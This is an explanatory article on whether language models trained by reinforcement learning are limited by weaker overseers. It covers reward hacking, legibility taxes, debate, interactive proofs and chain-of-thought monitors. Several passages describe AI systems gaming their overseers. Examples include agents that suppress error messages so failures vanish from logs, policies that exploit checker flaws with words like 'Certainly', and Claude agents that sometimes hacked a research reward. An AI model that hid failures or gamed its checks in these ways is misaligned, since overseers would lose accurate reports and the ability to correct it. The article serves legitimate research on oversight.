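# Do trained AI models converge to the comprehension level of their overseers?

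## What would it mean for a model to converge to its overseer's level?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text from large amounts of human writing. Developers then usually train them further by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, an overseer scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The overseer may be a person, another AI model or a short computer program, and it may be less able than the model. Training with a less able overseer might limit the model to the overseer's skill, leave the model's skill intact but make its answers simpler, or teach the model to write wrong answers that look right to the overseer.

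### Training on a score

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, because it acts as a rule for turning inputs, such as questions, into outputs, such as answers. They call the score the *reward*. In a typical training step, the policy writes several answers to one question and the overseer scores each of them. The algorithm then slightly changes the numbers inside the model to make answers like the better-scoring ones more likely. This repeats over thousands of questions. Training searches for the policy with the highest average r(x, y), where x is a question, y is the policy's answer and r is the reward. The formula doesn't include the real quality of y, which affects training only to the extent that the reward tracks it.

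One source of reward is human feedback, such as a chatbot user clicking the better of two drafts of a condolence letter. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) developed the modern version of this method on simulated robots and Atari video games. People saw pairs of one- or two-second clips and chose the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. It gives each clip a score s, and the predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 is exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)), so equal scores give 50% and a one-point lead for clip 1 gives about 73%. The policy, the network that chooses actions, then trains on scores from the reward model, which can score far more behaviour than anyone could watch. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions.

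A judge model is a language model whose verdict on an output serves as the reward. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together. The judge checks the reply against a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether it mentions the known interaction and whether it suggests asking a pharmacist. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on medical, legal and financial questions. Their judges marked each criterion as met or unmet, and criteria for bad behaviour had negative weights. The reward was the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total of the positive weights, so a perfect answer scored 1.

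A verifiable reward comes from a program, not from anyone's opinion. The program compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the policy's code against tests, much as an online quiz marks 5050 correct for the sum of the first hundred numbers. It rarely misjudges the answer, but it ignores how the policy reached it. Since nobody has to be able to read the working, it can drift until no person could follow it. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose working was hard to read and mixed several languages.

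### Two proofs and a reader who knows one method

West and colleagues also give a small example that helps break the question into parts. The task is to prove that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n+1)/2.

One proof uses induction. For n = 1, the formula gives 1·2/2 = 1, which is right. If the formula holds for some n, then adding the next number, n+1, gives n(n+1)/2 + (n+1) = (n+1)(n+2)/2, which is the formula for n+1. Since it holds for 1, it also holds for 2, then for 3, and so on.

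Another proof uses generating functions, which represent an infinite list of numbers as one algebraic expression by making them the coefficients of powers of x. The list 1, 2, 3, … becomes x + 2x² + 3x³ + …, which equals x/(1−x)². Multiplying by 1/(1−x) replaces each coefficient with the running total up to that point, so the totals 1, 3, 6, 10, … are the coefficients of x/(1−x)³. A standard expansion then gives n(n+1)/2 as the coefficient of xⁿ.

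Both proofs are correct. A reader who knows only induction can check every line of the induction proof but cannot follow even the start of the other. If that reader is the overseer and the policy knows both methods, "the policy converges to the overseer's level" could mean any of three things.

Convergence could mean that the policy's skill stops at the overseer's skill, which we can call the *ceiling* claim. A policy trained on this reader's approval would then be able to prove what the reader can prove and nothing more. Testing this requires problems whose answers the researchers know and have kept out of the training. The evidence supports the claim if the policy levels off at the overseer's own accuracy, that level moves when a stronger or weaker overseer takes over, and the same policy gets further under a better reward. Without those last two controls, the policy may have reached its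 own limit. A policy that becomes clearly more accurate than its overseer refutes the claim, at least as a strict rule. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report such a case in mathematics, where a policy trained by a judge that could solve 66.7% of the validation problems peaked at about 72.6%.

The *simplification* claim is that the policy's outputs become as simple as the overseer can follow. Its proofs would use induction instead of generating functions. Researchers can test this by giving the outputs to readers at the overseer's level and counting how often they tell a sound proof from a flawed one. They can also have a weaker model take over partway through a solution and see whether it can continue, which is the idea behind West and colleagues' tandem training. The claim fails if readers do no better after training than before,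 or if the policy keeps using generating functions and still gets rewarded. A policy with any level of skill could produce simple output. For example, it could find a result with generating functions in its private working and then write it up by induction.

The *appearance* claim is that outputs come to look right to the overseer whether or not they are. Consider an induction proof of the false formula n(n+1)/2 + 7 for the sum of the first n positive integers. If the formula holds for n, adding n+1 gives (n+1)(n+2)/2 + 7, which is the formula for n+1. The algebra is correct, and the error shows only in the starting case, n = 1, where the formula gives 8 instead of 1. A hurried reader who follows the algebra and skims the starting case will approve the proof, and training will make such proofs more common. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward by exploiting errors in how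 the overseer computes it, without doing the task better. If approval climbs while the share of correct answers stalls or falls, the overseer is accepting more wrong work, which supports the claim. A long training run in which approval and correctness rise together would count against it, especially if the overseer still catches errors when someone deliberately searches for ones that slip past.

A single experiment can provide evidence against a strict ceiling and for the appearance claim. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the policy first surpassed its judge and then, as training continued, produced more and more wrong answers that the judge accepted.

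### Why a weak overseer need not mean a weak policy

Overseers may be able to teach a model to do what they cannot, because a reward requires only checking a solution, which is often easier than finding one. The ceiling claim sounds like common sense if one assumes that people can teach only what they can do themselves.

Mathematical induction can confirm a formula but cannot supply one. For example, the sum of the first n fifth powers is n²(n+1)²(2n²+2n−1)/12. Few people who know only induction would ever find this formula, but any of them could verify it with some patience. They could therefore reward a policy for correct formulas far beyond what they could discover themselves.

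*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) bases its research programme on the explicit assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, so users can train agents to do things the users could not do themselves. The paper makes an exception for bare yes-or-no answers, which may be as hard to judge as to produce. It argues that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, since an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. But asking for an explanation helps only if the overseer can follow it, which the reader faced with generating functions cannot do.

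How much easier it is to check a task than to do it depends on the task. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Checking every factual statement in an essay may take longer than writing them did, and a diet that takes one sentence to propose could take years to test. Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for competition problems and good test cases do for code.

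The P versus NP problem is a formal version of this question in computer science. It concerns whether a computer that can quickly check solutions to a problem can always quickly find them too. The problem was still open in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026), although that same month models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP≠VNP, an algebraic analogue. Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) explains that mathematicians had long seen this analogue as a warm-up. We would learn little about overseers in general even from a proof that P differs from NP, because it would concern problems whose solutions are quick to check, and much of what people want from AI is not quick to check. For instance, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but there is no general method for determining whether an arbitrary program will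 stop.

It also matters whether a person or a program does the checking. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program verifies each step, so a computer can check it even though no person could read it through.

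Plesner and colleagues found that a more accurate judge often does not train a better model. On their hard health questions, two judges agreed about equally well with much stronger reference models. One, Gemma 4 26B, trained some of the best policies (the models being trained) in the study, while policies trained by the other, Qwen3 8B, ended up worse than they had started. Very weak judges also did harm. However, most of the judges were larger than the policies, which had at most 8 billion parameters, so the result applies more to judges that make errors than to judges less capable than the models they grade.

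When a model outclasses its overseer, much depends on how the overseer treats outputs it cannot check. If the overseer rejects every proof that uses generating functions, the policy has reason to switch to induction. This is simplification, and the policy does worse on problems where it has no inductive proof. If the overseer instead approves such proofs because they look sophisticated, the policy earns reward for sophisticated-looking text whether or not it is correct, which makes reward hacking possible.

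### Where the worry came from

Early work on human feedback raised both the hope that a model could surpass its overseer and the worry that it would only learn to look correct. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced Christiano and colleagues' method, described a simulated robot that learned a backflip from about 900 bits of feedback, given by a person in less than an hour. People can easily recognise a backflip, even though it is hard to specify. Some policies trained with the method played Atari games better than people do, which is evidence against a strict ceiling at the overseer's level. But the announcement also warned that the method was "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition" about what looks correct. For example, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp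 it. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

Better visual cues do not help when the task itself is hard. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveys evidence that people cannot evaluate hard tasks well and can be misled. It classes both problems as fundamental, meaning that no improved form of human feedback would fully remove them. In one study it cites, evaluators of machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

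One response is to train for outputs that are easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls an output *legible* to a reader who can understand it well enough to spot any errors, so the generating-function proof is legible to a mathematician but not to someone who knows only induction. In the paper's experiments on school mathematics, training a model against a much smaller one kept its solutions legible to people, but the model solved fewer problems than one trained for correctness alone, a shortfall the paper calls a *legibility tax*.

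They cite Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) for the idea of a tax. Leike, the lead author of the 2018 research programme, used "alignment tax" for any added development expense, delay before release or loss of performance that comes from making an AI system behave as intended. He guessed that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, had cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. The performance tax is the relevant one here. If a model scores Z on some ability before alignment training and a lower Z′ after it, the difference is the tax. Leike preferred to express it as the extra computation the aligned model needs to get back to Z, so a model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. The tax can also be negative, since alignment training sometimes improves scores.

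Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who care about an ability will move to a rival whose model has more of it. He thought a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, because they are not competing for customers. The argument about competition implies that developers may decline to train for readable answers even when they know how.

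A legibility tax is a much weaker limit than a ceiling at the overseer's level. Suppose an overseer can solve 50% of a set of problems. A policy solves 95% of them when trained only for correctness and 85% when also trained to be legible. The tax is ten percentage points, but the legible policy still scores 35 points higher than its overseer.

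## What does theory predict about training against a limited overseer?

In theory, training against a limited overseer can simplify a policy's answers, make the policy better at the task than its overseer, or teach it to mislead the overseer. The outcome depends on how often the overseer accepts right and wrong answers of each kind. The overseer's skill at the task matters only through its effect on those rates.

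### A formula for what training favours

Suppose a policy can attack a set of problems with several strategies, such as proving formulas by induction or with generating functions. A strategy gives a right answer with probability p. The overseer accepts the strategy's right answers at rate a and its wrong answers at rate b, and every accepted answer earns a reward of 1. The strategy's average reward is then

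p·a + (1−p)·b

The first term is the reward from right answers and the second is the reward from wrong ones. Training favours the strategy with the largest total. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Strategy | Chance of being right (p) | Right answers accepted (a) | Wrong answers accepted (b) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Complex | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.56 |
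| Polished | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 |

If the policy has only the simple and complex strategies, training selects the simple one, even though it is 20 percentage points less accurate. The overseer never accepts a wrong answer in this case, but it rejects 30% of the correct complex answers because it can't follow them, and those rejections are enough to cause simplification.

The complex strategy wins if 0.8·a is more than 0.6, so the overseer has to accept more than 75% of that strategy's right answers. This condition doesn't depend on how many problems the overseer could solve alone. An overseer who could solve 30% of them would still train the policy to 80% accuracy, provided they recognised enough of the right answers. Even the simple strategy would bring the policy to 60%, twice the overseer's own accuracy.

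The polished strategy is wrong half the time, but its wrong answers look good, so it earns more reward than either of the others. It beats the simple strategy whenever b is above 0.2. If the overseer learned to recognise every right complex answer, the complex strategy's reward would rise only to 0.80, which ties with the polished strategy. The overseer can make deception unprofitable only by getting better at rejecting wrong answers.

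### When the overseer sees only part of what happened

An overseer may also accept bad work because it cannot see the evidence of failure. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case for training on human feedback. An agent produces a sequence of events with a true value G. The human evaluator sees only an observation of those events, such as a log file, and forms a belief about which events might have produced it. The average value under that belief is G_obs, which measures how good the events look to the evaluator. A policy's true performance J is the average of G over the event sequences it produces, and its apparent performance J_obs is the average of G_obs. If the same events always produce the same observation, and the evaluator supplies unlimited comparisons, standard training favours the policy with the highest J_obs.

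The overestimation error of a sequence is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero again. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two ways in which a policy can go wrong, each relative to some reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent performance. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.
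- *Overjustification* means that the policy has a lower average underestimation error but a lower true performance. It gives the evaluator a more accurate picture, at too high a price. The paper's example is a PhD student who spends the whole of a weekly meeting going over last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

Their main theorem compares a policy that has the highest apparent performance (J_obs) but not the highest true performance (J) with a policy that has the highest J but not the highest J_obs. Relative to the truly best policy, the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, J_obs − J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore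 have more overestimation, which gives deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which gives overjustification.

The paper illustrates this with an agent that installs software through a terminal while the evaluator reads the log. The agent first installs a graphics driver, which earns 1 point. It can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. This attempt earns 10 points if it works and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The evaluator would deduct a further r points for a hidden failure.

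Suppose the installation works half the time and r = 1. Installing openly is worth 0.5·11 + 0.5·(−4) = 3.5 points on average. Installing with errors hidden is worth 0.5·11 + 0.5·(−5) = 3 points, so the open method is better. But when the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failure (−5 points) or never tried (1 point). If the evaluator thinks these are equally likely, it values such a log at −2 points. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5·11 + 0.5·(−2) = 4.5 points, more than the 3.5 for installing openly, so training selects it.

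In general, hiding errors earns more reward than installing openly unless the evaluator assigns a probability above 5/(5+r) to a hidden failure. With r = 1, that threshold is about 83%. In training runs with a simulated evaluator, the switch between hiding errors and installing openly came exactly at the predicted threshold.

In a second version of the example, the agent installs a package called NumPy, and a successful installation normally leaves no message. The agent can turn on a detailed log that proves success, but the evaluator would rather not read it. With a 50% chance of success and a penalty of 1 for the log, the best policy is to install without the log, but training never leads to this policy, however much the evaluator trusts silence. If the evaluator's confidence that silence means success is below 30%, the agent produces the log, which is overjustification. If it is above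 30%, the agent skips the installation and benefits from the evaluator's optimism, which is deceptive inflation.

Both failures fit the acceptance-rate formula. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and an accepted answer looks like a right one, then reward minus accuracy is (1−p)·b − p·(1−a). The first term is the overestimation error, the share of answers that are wrong but accepted. The second is the underestimation error, the share that are right but rejected.

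In the invented example, the complex strategy is actually the best, and the overseer rejects a right answer in 24% of cases. The simple strategy removes this underestimation but is 20 percentage points less accurate. Simplification that reduces accuracy is therefore a form of overjustification. The polished strategy shows deceptive inflation because the overseer accepts a wrong answer in 30% of cases, compared with none for the complex strategy. It also shows overjustification because it eliminates the rejections of right answers and is less accurate than the complex strategy.

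A limited view alone isn't enough to cause these failures. Lang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator knew exactly which policy produced the log, and reasoned perfectly about it, apparent and true performance would be equal. An evaluator who knew that the agent discards error messages would read a silent log correctly. No real evaluator has this knowledge, but a training method could try to correct for the evaluator's beliefs. In small simulations, Lang and colleagues gave the algorithm the evaluator's exact beliefs, and the correction produced the best policy in three of four settings. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful CUDA installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent was set to discard errors, so the feedback couldn't be used to determine the separate value of each case.

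### Why a noisy judge is not a ceiling

The outlook is better if the overseer's errors are random. Then a and b are the same for every strategy, and the average reward is b + (a−b)·p. As long as the overseer accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, a more accurate strategy earns more reward.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out what this implies for GRPO, a common training algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question. In the paper's model, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero if a is greater than b, stays the same if they are equal, and grows towards 100% if a is smaller. Random errors slow the learning but do not change where it ends. The policy must occasionally produce a right answer at the start, because otherwise there is none to reinforce. In an experiment with a small model trained on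 Python programming with artificial errors in the reward, accuracy on new problems rose or fell as predicted.

Other experiments mostly agree with the theory. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automated rewards. In one study, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still improved from about 5% to 72% on competition mathematics problems, compared with 76% under correct rewards. But a different model collapsed when only 30% were flipped, even though a was still well above b. The theory seems to predict the direction of change correctly for many models, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular training run will be stable.

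A judge that gives graded scores isn't a ceiling either, as a calculation about *best-of-n* selection shows. The policy writes n answers and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Measure true quality and the judge's score in standard deviations from their averages, and suppose that both follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ. An answer with score s then has an expected quality of ρ·s, because the rest of its score is noise. If m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, the chosen answer has an expected score of m(n), so the expected gain in true quality is

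ρ·m(n)

For 16 answers, m(16) is about 1.77, so a judge with ρ = 0.5 gives a gain of about 0.88 standard deviations. Such a poor judge would pick the better of two random answers only two-thirds of the time, yet it delivers half the gain of a perfect judge. With 1,000 answers, the gain rises to 1.62. The gain is relative to the policy's own average, so the judge can improve on answers that it could never have written itself.

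The scores will overstate improvements in quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a formula for the case where the score equals true quality plus independent noise. Selecting for a high score raises both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. If the correlation ρ between score and true quality is 0.5, three-quarters of the variance in the scores is noise, so the highest-scoring answer's true quality improves by only a quarter as much as its score, on average. Still, under these assumptions true quality keeps rising with the score.

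A judge that only accepts or rejects answers limits what selection can achieve. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives the chance of success when the policy writes n answers to a question and submits one at random from those the judge accepts. As n grows, success approaches the judge's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are right. In the notation used here, precision is p·a / (p·a + (1−p)·b). For the polished strategy, it is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, no matter how many answers the policy writes.

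But this limit depends on the policy's accuracy as well as the judge's errors, so training can change it. Suppose training on the accepted answers made the policy 62.5% accurate. With the same judge, about 74% of the accepted answers would then be correct, and about 82% after another round. Each round multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by a/b. This is a simplified explanation of why random errors slow training without capping it, and it holds only if a and b stay the same as the policy changes.

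### Why the correlation can fail under stronger optimisation

A judge's correlation with true quality mostly reflects ordinary answers, so it can be a poor guide to the answers that optimisation selects. Suppose, in the best-of-n example, that one answer in a thousand contains a phrase that the judge scores above everything else, and that such answers are three standard deviations worse than average. With 16 answers, the expected gain falls only slightly, from 0.88 to 0.82. With 100 answers, it is 0.85. With 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the phrase, and the expected gain becomes an expected loss of 1.30. Someone who tested the judge on 200 random answers would miss the flaw about four times in five.

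This pattern is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) found that optimising an imperfect reward past a critical point often lowered true performance in a wide range of simulated environments. Not every error in the reward has this effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a judge that adds the same constant to every score, so that all its scores are wrong but it still ranks the answers perfectly.

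The flaw can be broader than a single phrase. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) includes a simulation of best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n samples, with n up to 65,536. Each score was the sample's true value plus an independent error. When the errors were normally distributed, the true value of the chosen sample kept rising with n. When extreme errors were very frequent, the true value never rose significantly above zero, because the top scores came almost entirely from huge errors. A judge that is sometimes very wrong may therefore be worse to optimise against than one that is often slightly wrong.

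Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. A majority vote then lowers the share of accepted answers that are right if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers.

Training can make matters worse than selection, because it changes the policy until once-rare answers become common, so the rates a and b shift during training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training small models to add and subtract decimals. Their checker was correct except for one rule they had inserted. When the rule rejected right answers in a certain format, the policy switched to another format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. This adaptation to the overseer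 was harmless, since the other format did not reduce accuracy.

Rules that accepted wrong answers did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy began its answers with that word and stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write imitation code with an arbitrary number as the output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. For one model, Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 64.3% with the "Certainly" rule and 0.6% with the "python" rule, compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker. The share of wrong answers that the checker accepted at the start did not predict the outcome.

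These flaws were artificial and chosen to be easy to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) looked at real but weak software tests, which let some faulty programs pass. In three model families, the faulty programs that passed did not become more common during training. The tests still favoured correct programs on average, and the policies apparently found no reliable way to exploit the gaps. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the wider literature that whether the policy can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

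*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) gives a more pessimistic result for qualities that the overseer doesn't check at all. It proves, from five assumptions that include limited resources and effective optimisation, that an optimised agent puts too little effort into these qualities. For example, if a judge checks whether a medical answer is complete but not whether its citations are real, effort spent on accurate citations doesn't raise the score. The theorem implies that some distortion will remain under any finite evaluation, but not that the policy gets worse overall, since the checked qualities may improve by more than the unchecked ones decline.

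### What a weak verifier can check

Computer scientists have studied a related problem since the 1980s under the name *interactive proofs*. A weak verifier questions a much more powerful prover and decides whether to believe its claim. The prover may lie, so the verifier needs questions that a dishonest prover cannot reliably answer.

In a standard illustration, a prover tries to convince a colour-blind verifier that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The verifier puts the balls behind their back, secretly flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. The prover always knows if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same, with about a one-in-a-million chance of being right in all 20 of 20 rounds. Twenty correct answers therefore give the verifier good evidence of a colour difference that they cannot see.

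A good protocol needs two properties. *Completeness* means an honest prover with a true claim convinces the verifier. *Soundness* means no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with small probability. An overseer could achieve completeness alone by accepting every claim, or soundness alone by rejecting every claim.

Debate extends the idea to two provers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol for a long computation that involves chance. One AI system makes a claim about the result and then, step by step, states the probability of each next bit. Its opponent can accept or dispute each step. The verifier rules only on the disputed step, and that ruling decides the debate, so the verifier can oversee a computation it could not feasibly run. According to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), formal debate requires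 completeness against every opponent and soundness against every cheating prover, even if they have unlimited computing power.

Human verifiers also make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore bases its guarantees on two limits for each round, one on how often a check passes a false claim and one on how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these limits are 50% and 10%, a false claim passes any one round at most 60% of the time, and passes 20 independent rounds less than once in 25,000 attempts. But an honest prover could also fail, since the person makes at least one mistake in up to 88% of such sessions. Allowing a few failures would help honest provers but make cheating easier. And if the person makes the same mistake every time, extra rounds add little protection.

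Kirchner and colleagues adapted completeness and soundness to language models in their work on legible solutions. The verifier v gives each solution a score from 0 to 1. Completeness requires that, for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and scores 1. Soundness requires that every incorrect solution from any prover in the same model family scores 0. In the acceptance-rate formula, completeness means the helpful prover has p = 1 and a = 1, and soundness means b = 0 for every strategy such a prover could use.

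Their Theorem 1 connects these properties to a game. The prover is assigned either a helpful role, where it should give correct solutions, or a "sneaky" role, where it should give incorrect ones. A solution that fits the role always earns more than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, those with higher verifier scores earn more. The verifier loses points for misjudging either correct or incorrect solutions. It moves first, choosing its scoring rule knowing that the prover will respond as well as possible. An outcome in which neither side can then do better is called a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. The theorem states that if provers can be any fixed mapping from problems to solutions, a verifier and helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they form such an equilibrium with some sneaky prover.

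To see why soundness holds, suppose the verifier gave some incorrect solution a score above 0 at equilibrium. The sneaky prover could then get a higher reward by switching to that solution, so this would not be an equilibrium.

Real models break several of the theorem's assumptions. Language models choose their words partly at random, and they can represent only some of the possible mappings from problems to solutions. Training may also fail to find the best response, so a verifier could look sound only because the sneaky prover hasn't yet found its weaknesses. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and looked only for approximate completeness and soundness in their experiments. The reward that worked best in training also broke the theorem's conditions, because it penalised every solution with a below-average verifier score, even one that fitted the prover's role.

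For a limited overseer, the proof's most important assumption is that the verifier makes no errors at equilibrium. This is reasonable if the verifier can be any function, but a small model or a hurried person may have no error-free rule available. For example, the reader who knows only induction has no such rule for proofs that use generating functions. The theorem describes what an adequate verifier would achieve, but leaves open whether a verifier much weaker than the prover can be adequate.

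## How can the capability tax be measured?

A *capability tax* is the task performance a model loses when it is trained to satisfy a limited overseer as well as, or instead of, the true goal. To measure this loss, researchers need to compare two policies trained from the same model under different rewards, because one policy's accuracy doesn't show how well the model would have done under another reward. They also need to measure any benefit to the overseer, such as answers that are easier to check or reasoning that shows what the model is doing.

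### Measures of lost skill

The most direct measure compares two copies of one starting model. Researchers train one copy for correctness alone and the other with the limited overseer, give both the same amount of training, and test them on the same new problems:

tax = accuracy when trained for correctness alone − accuracy when trained with the overseer

If the overseer's job is to make answers legible, this is the legibility tax.

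The tax doesn't show how far a policy has moved beyond its overseer. For that, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced *performance gap recovered*, or PGR. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. A much stronger model then trained on those labels, errors included, while another copy of the strong model trained on correct labels to provide a ceiling. The formula is

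PGR = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

where the method is the strong model trained on weak labels and the baseline is the weak supervisor's own accuracy. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as with correct labels.

Here is an invented example. A policy solves 90% of the test problems when trained for correctness and 80% when trained by a judge. The tax is 10 percentage points whatever the judge's own skill, but the PGR depends heavily on it:

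| Judge's own accuracy | Tax | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points | 75% |
| 75% | 10 points | 33% |
| 88% | 10 points | −400% |

The last row shows how unstable PGR becomes when the gap is small. In one comparison in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), the weak model scored 89.4% and the strong ceiling 89.1%, so PGR was meaningless. On school mathematics, the same two models were one point apart, so a change of a tenth of a point in accuracy would move PGR by ten percentage points. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports test accuracy instead of PGR because the differences in PGR between weak models were not informative.

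The performance gap recovered (PGR) also depends on the baseline. Kenton and colleagues report a PGR of 45% for debate training, in which a critic argues against each solution before the judge decides. Their baseline was the policy trained by the judge without a critic, which peaked at 72.6%. Debate reached 74.7%, and training with a verifiable reward reached 77.3%. If the baseline were the judge's own score of 66.7%, as in Burns and colleagues' definition, the PGR would be 76% for debate and 56% for training without a critic.

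The ceiling isn't a true limit either. Burns and colleagues describe it, intuitively, as everything the strong model knows, but a weak supervisor may know things that the strong model doesn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that counting every question that either model gets right can give a higher ceiling.

A high PGR may also hold only for the models it was measured on. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 with one pair of small models, and a team of Claude agents then reached 0.97. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain vanished in production. Anthropic also found that the agents sometimes hacked the reward, so PGR needs safeguards when agents optimize for it.

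### Measures of what the reader gains

Kirchner and colleagues measured legibility by giving paid contractors 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. They recorded how often the contractors were right and how long they took when they were. Both measures can mislead. If 90 of 100 solutions are correct, a contractor who approves everything is right 90% of the time. A policy that becomes more accurate can therefore raise the contractors' scores without writing more clearly, unless the test contains fixed shares of correct and incorrect solutions. And if the average time covers only right verdicts, it leaves out the solutions that the contractors misjudged.

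For an automated verifier, the main risk is a high false-positive rate, which is b in the acceptance-rate formula, the share of wrong answers accepted. It means little without a, the share of right answers accepted. Kenton and colleagues combine both kinds of error in the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

The judge accepts TP right answers and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong answers and FN right ones. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores about 0. The researchers treat a fall in this score during training as reward hacking.

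Kirchner and colleagues tested verifiers against deliberate attack by training new provers to fool each one and counting the training steps until an attack succeeded. For two of their three attacks, success meant that 95% of the prover's answers were wrong and the verifier scored those wrong answers as high as a helpful prover's right ones. This test covers only the attacks that someone tries. Another measure of the reader's gain is *transfer utility*, which is how much a model's working helps a weaker model solve the problem.

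### Measures of reasoning text

Many models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning, before their final answer. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a language model rate this text from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether the user could follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same output). They rate the text only when the task is hard and the answer is correct, because the model may not need the text for an easy task, and the text behind a wrong answer may be poor simply because the model was confused.

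*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ratings by their geometric mean, √(coverage × legibility). Complete reasoning in an unreadable code scores √(4 × 0) = 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 2. The ratings don't test whether the text reflects the model's actual computation, and Emmons and colleagues warn that they are no substitute for tests against models that try to evade a monitor. The ratings also leave little room to detect improvement, because the five models that Emmons and colleagues tested scored between 95% and almost 100% of the maximum on both qualities.

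A monitor is a model that reads another model's reasoning to detect misbehaviour, and the *g-mean²* score measures whether it can use that reasoning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes a simple form of the score, which multiplies the share of bad cases that the monitor flags by the share of innocent cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

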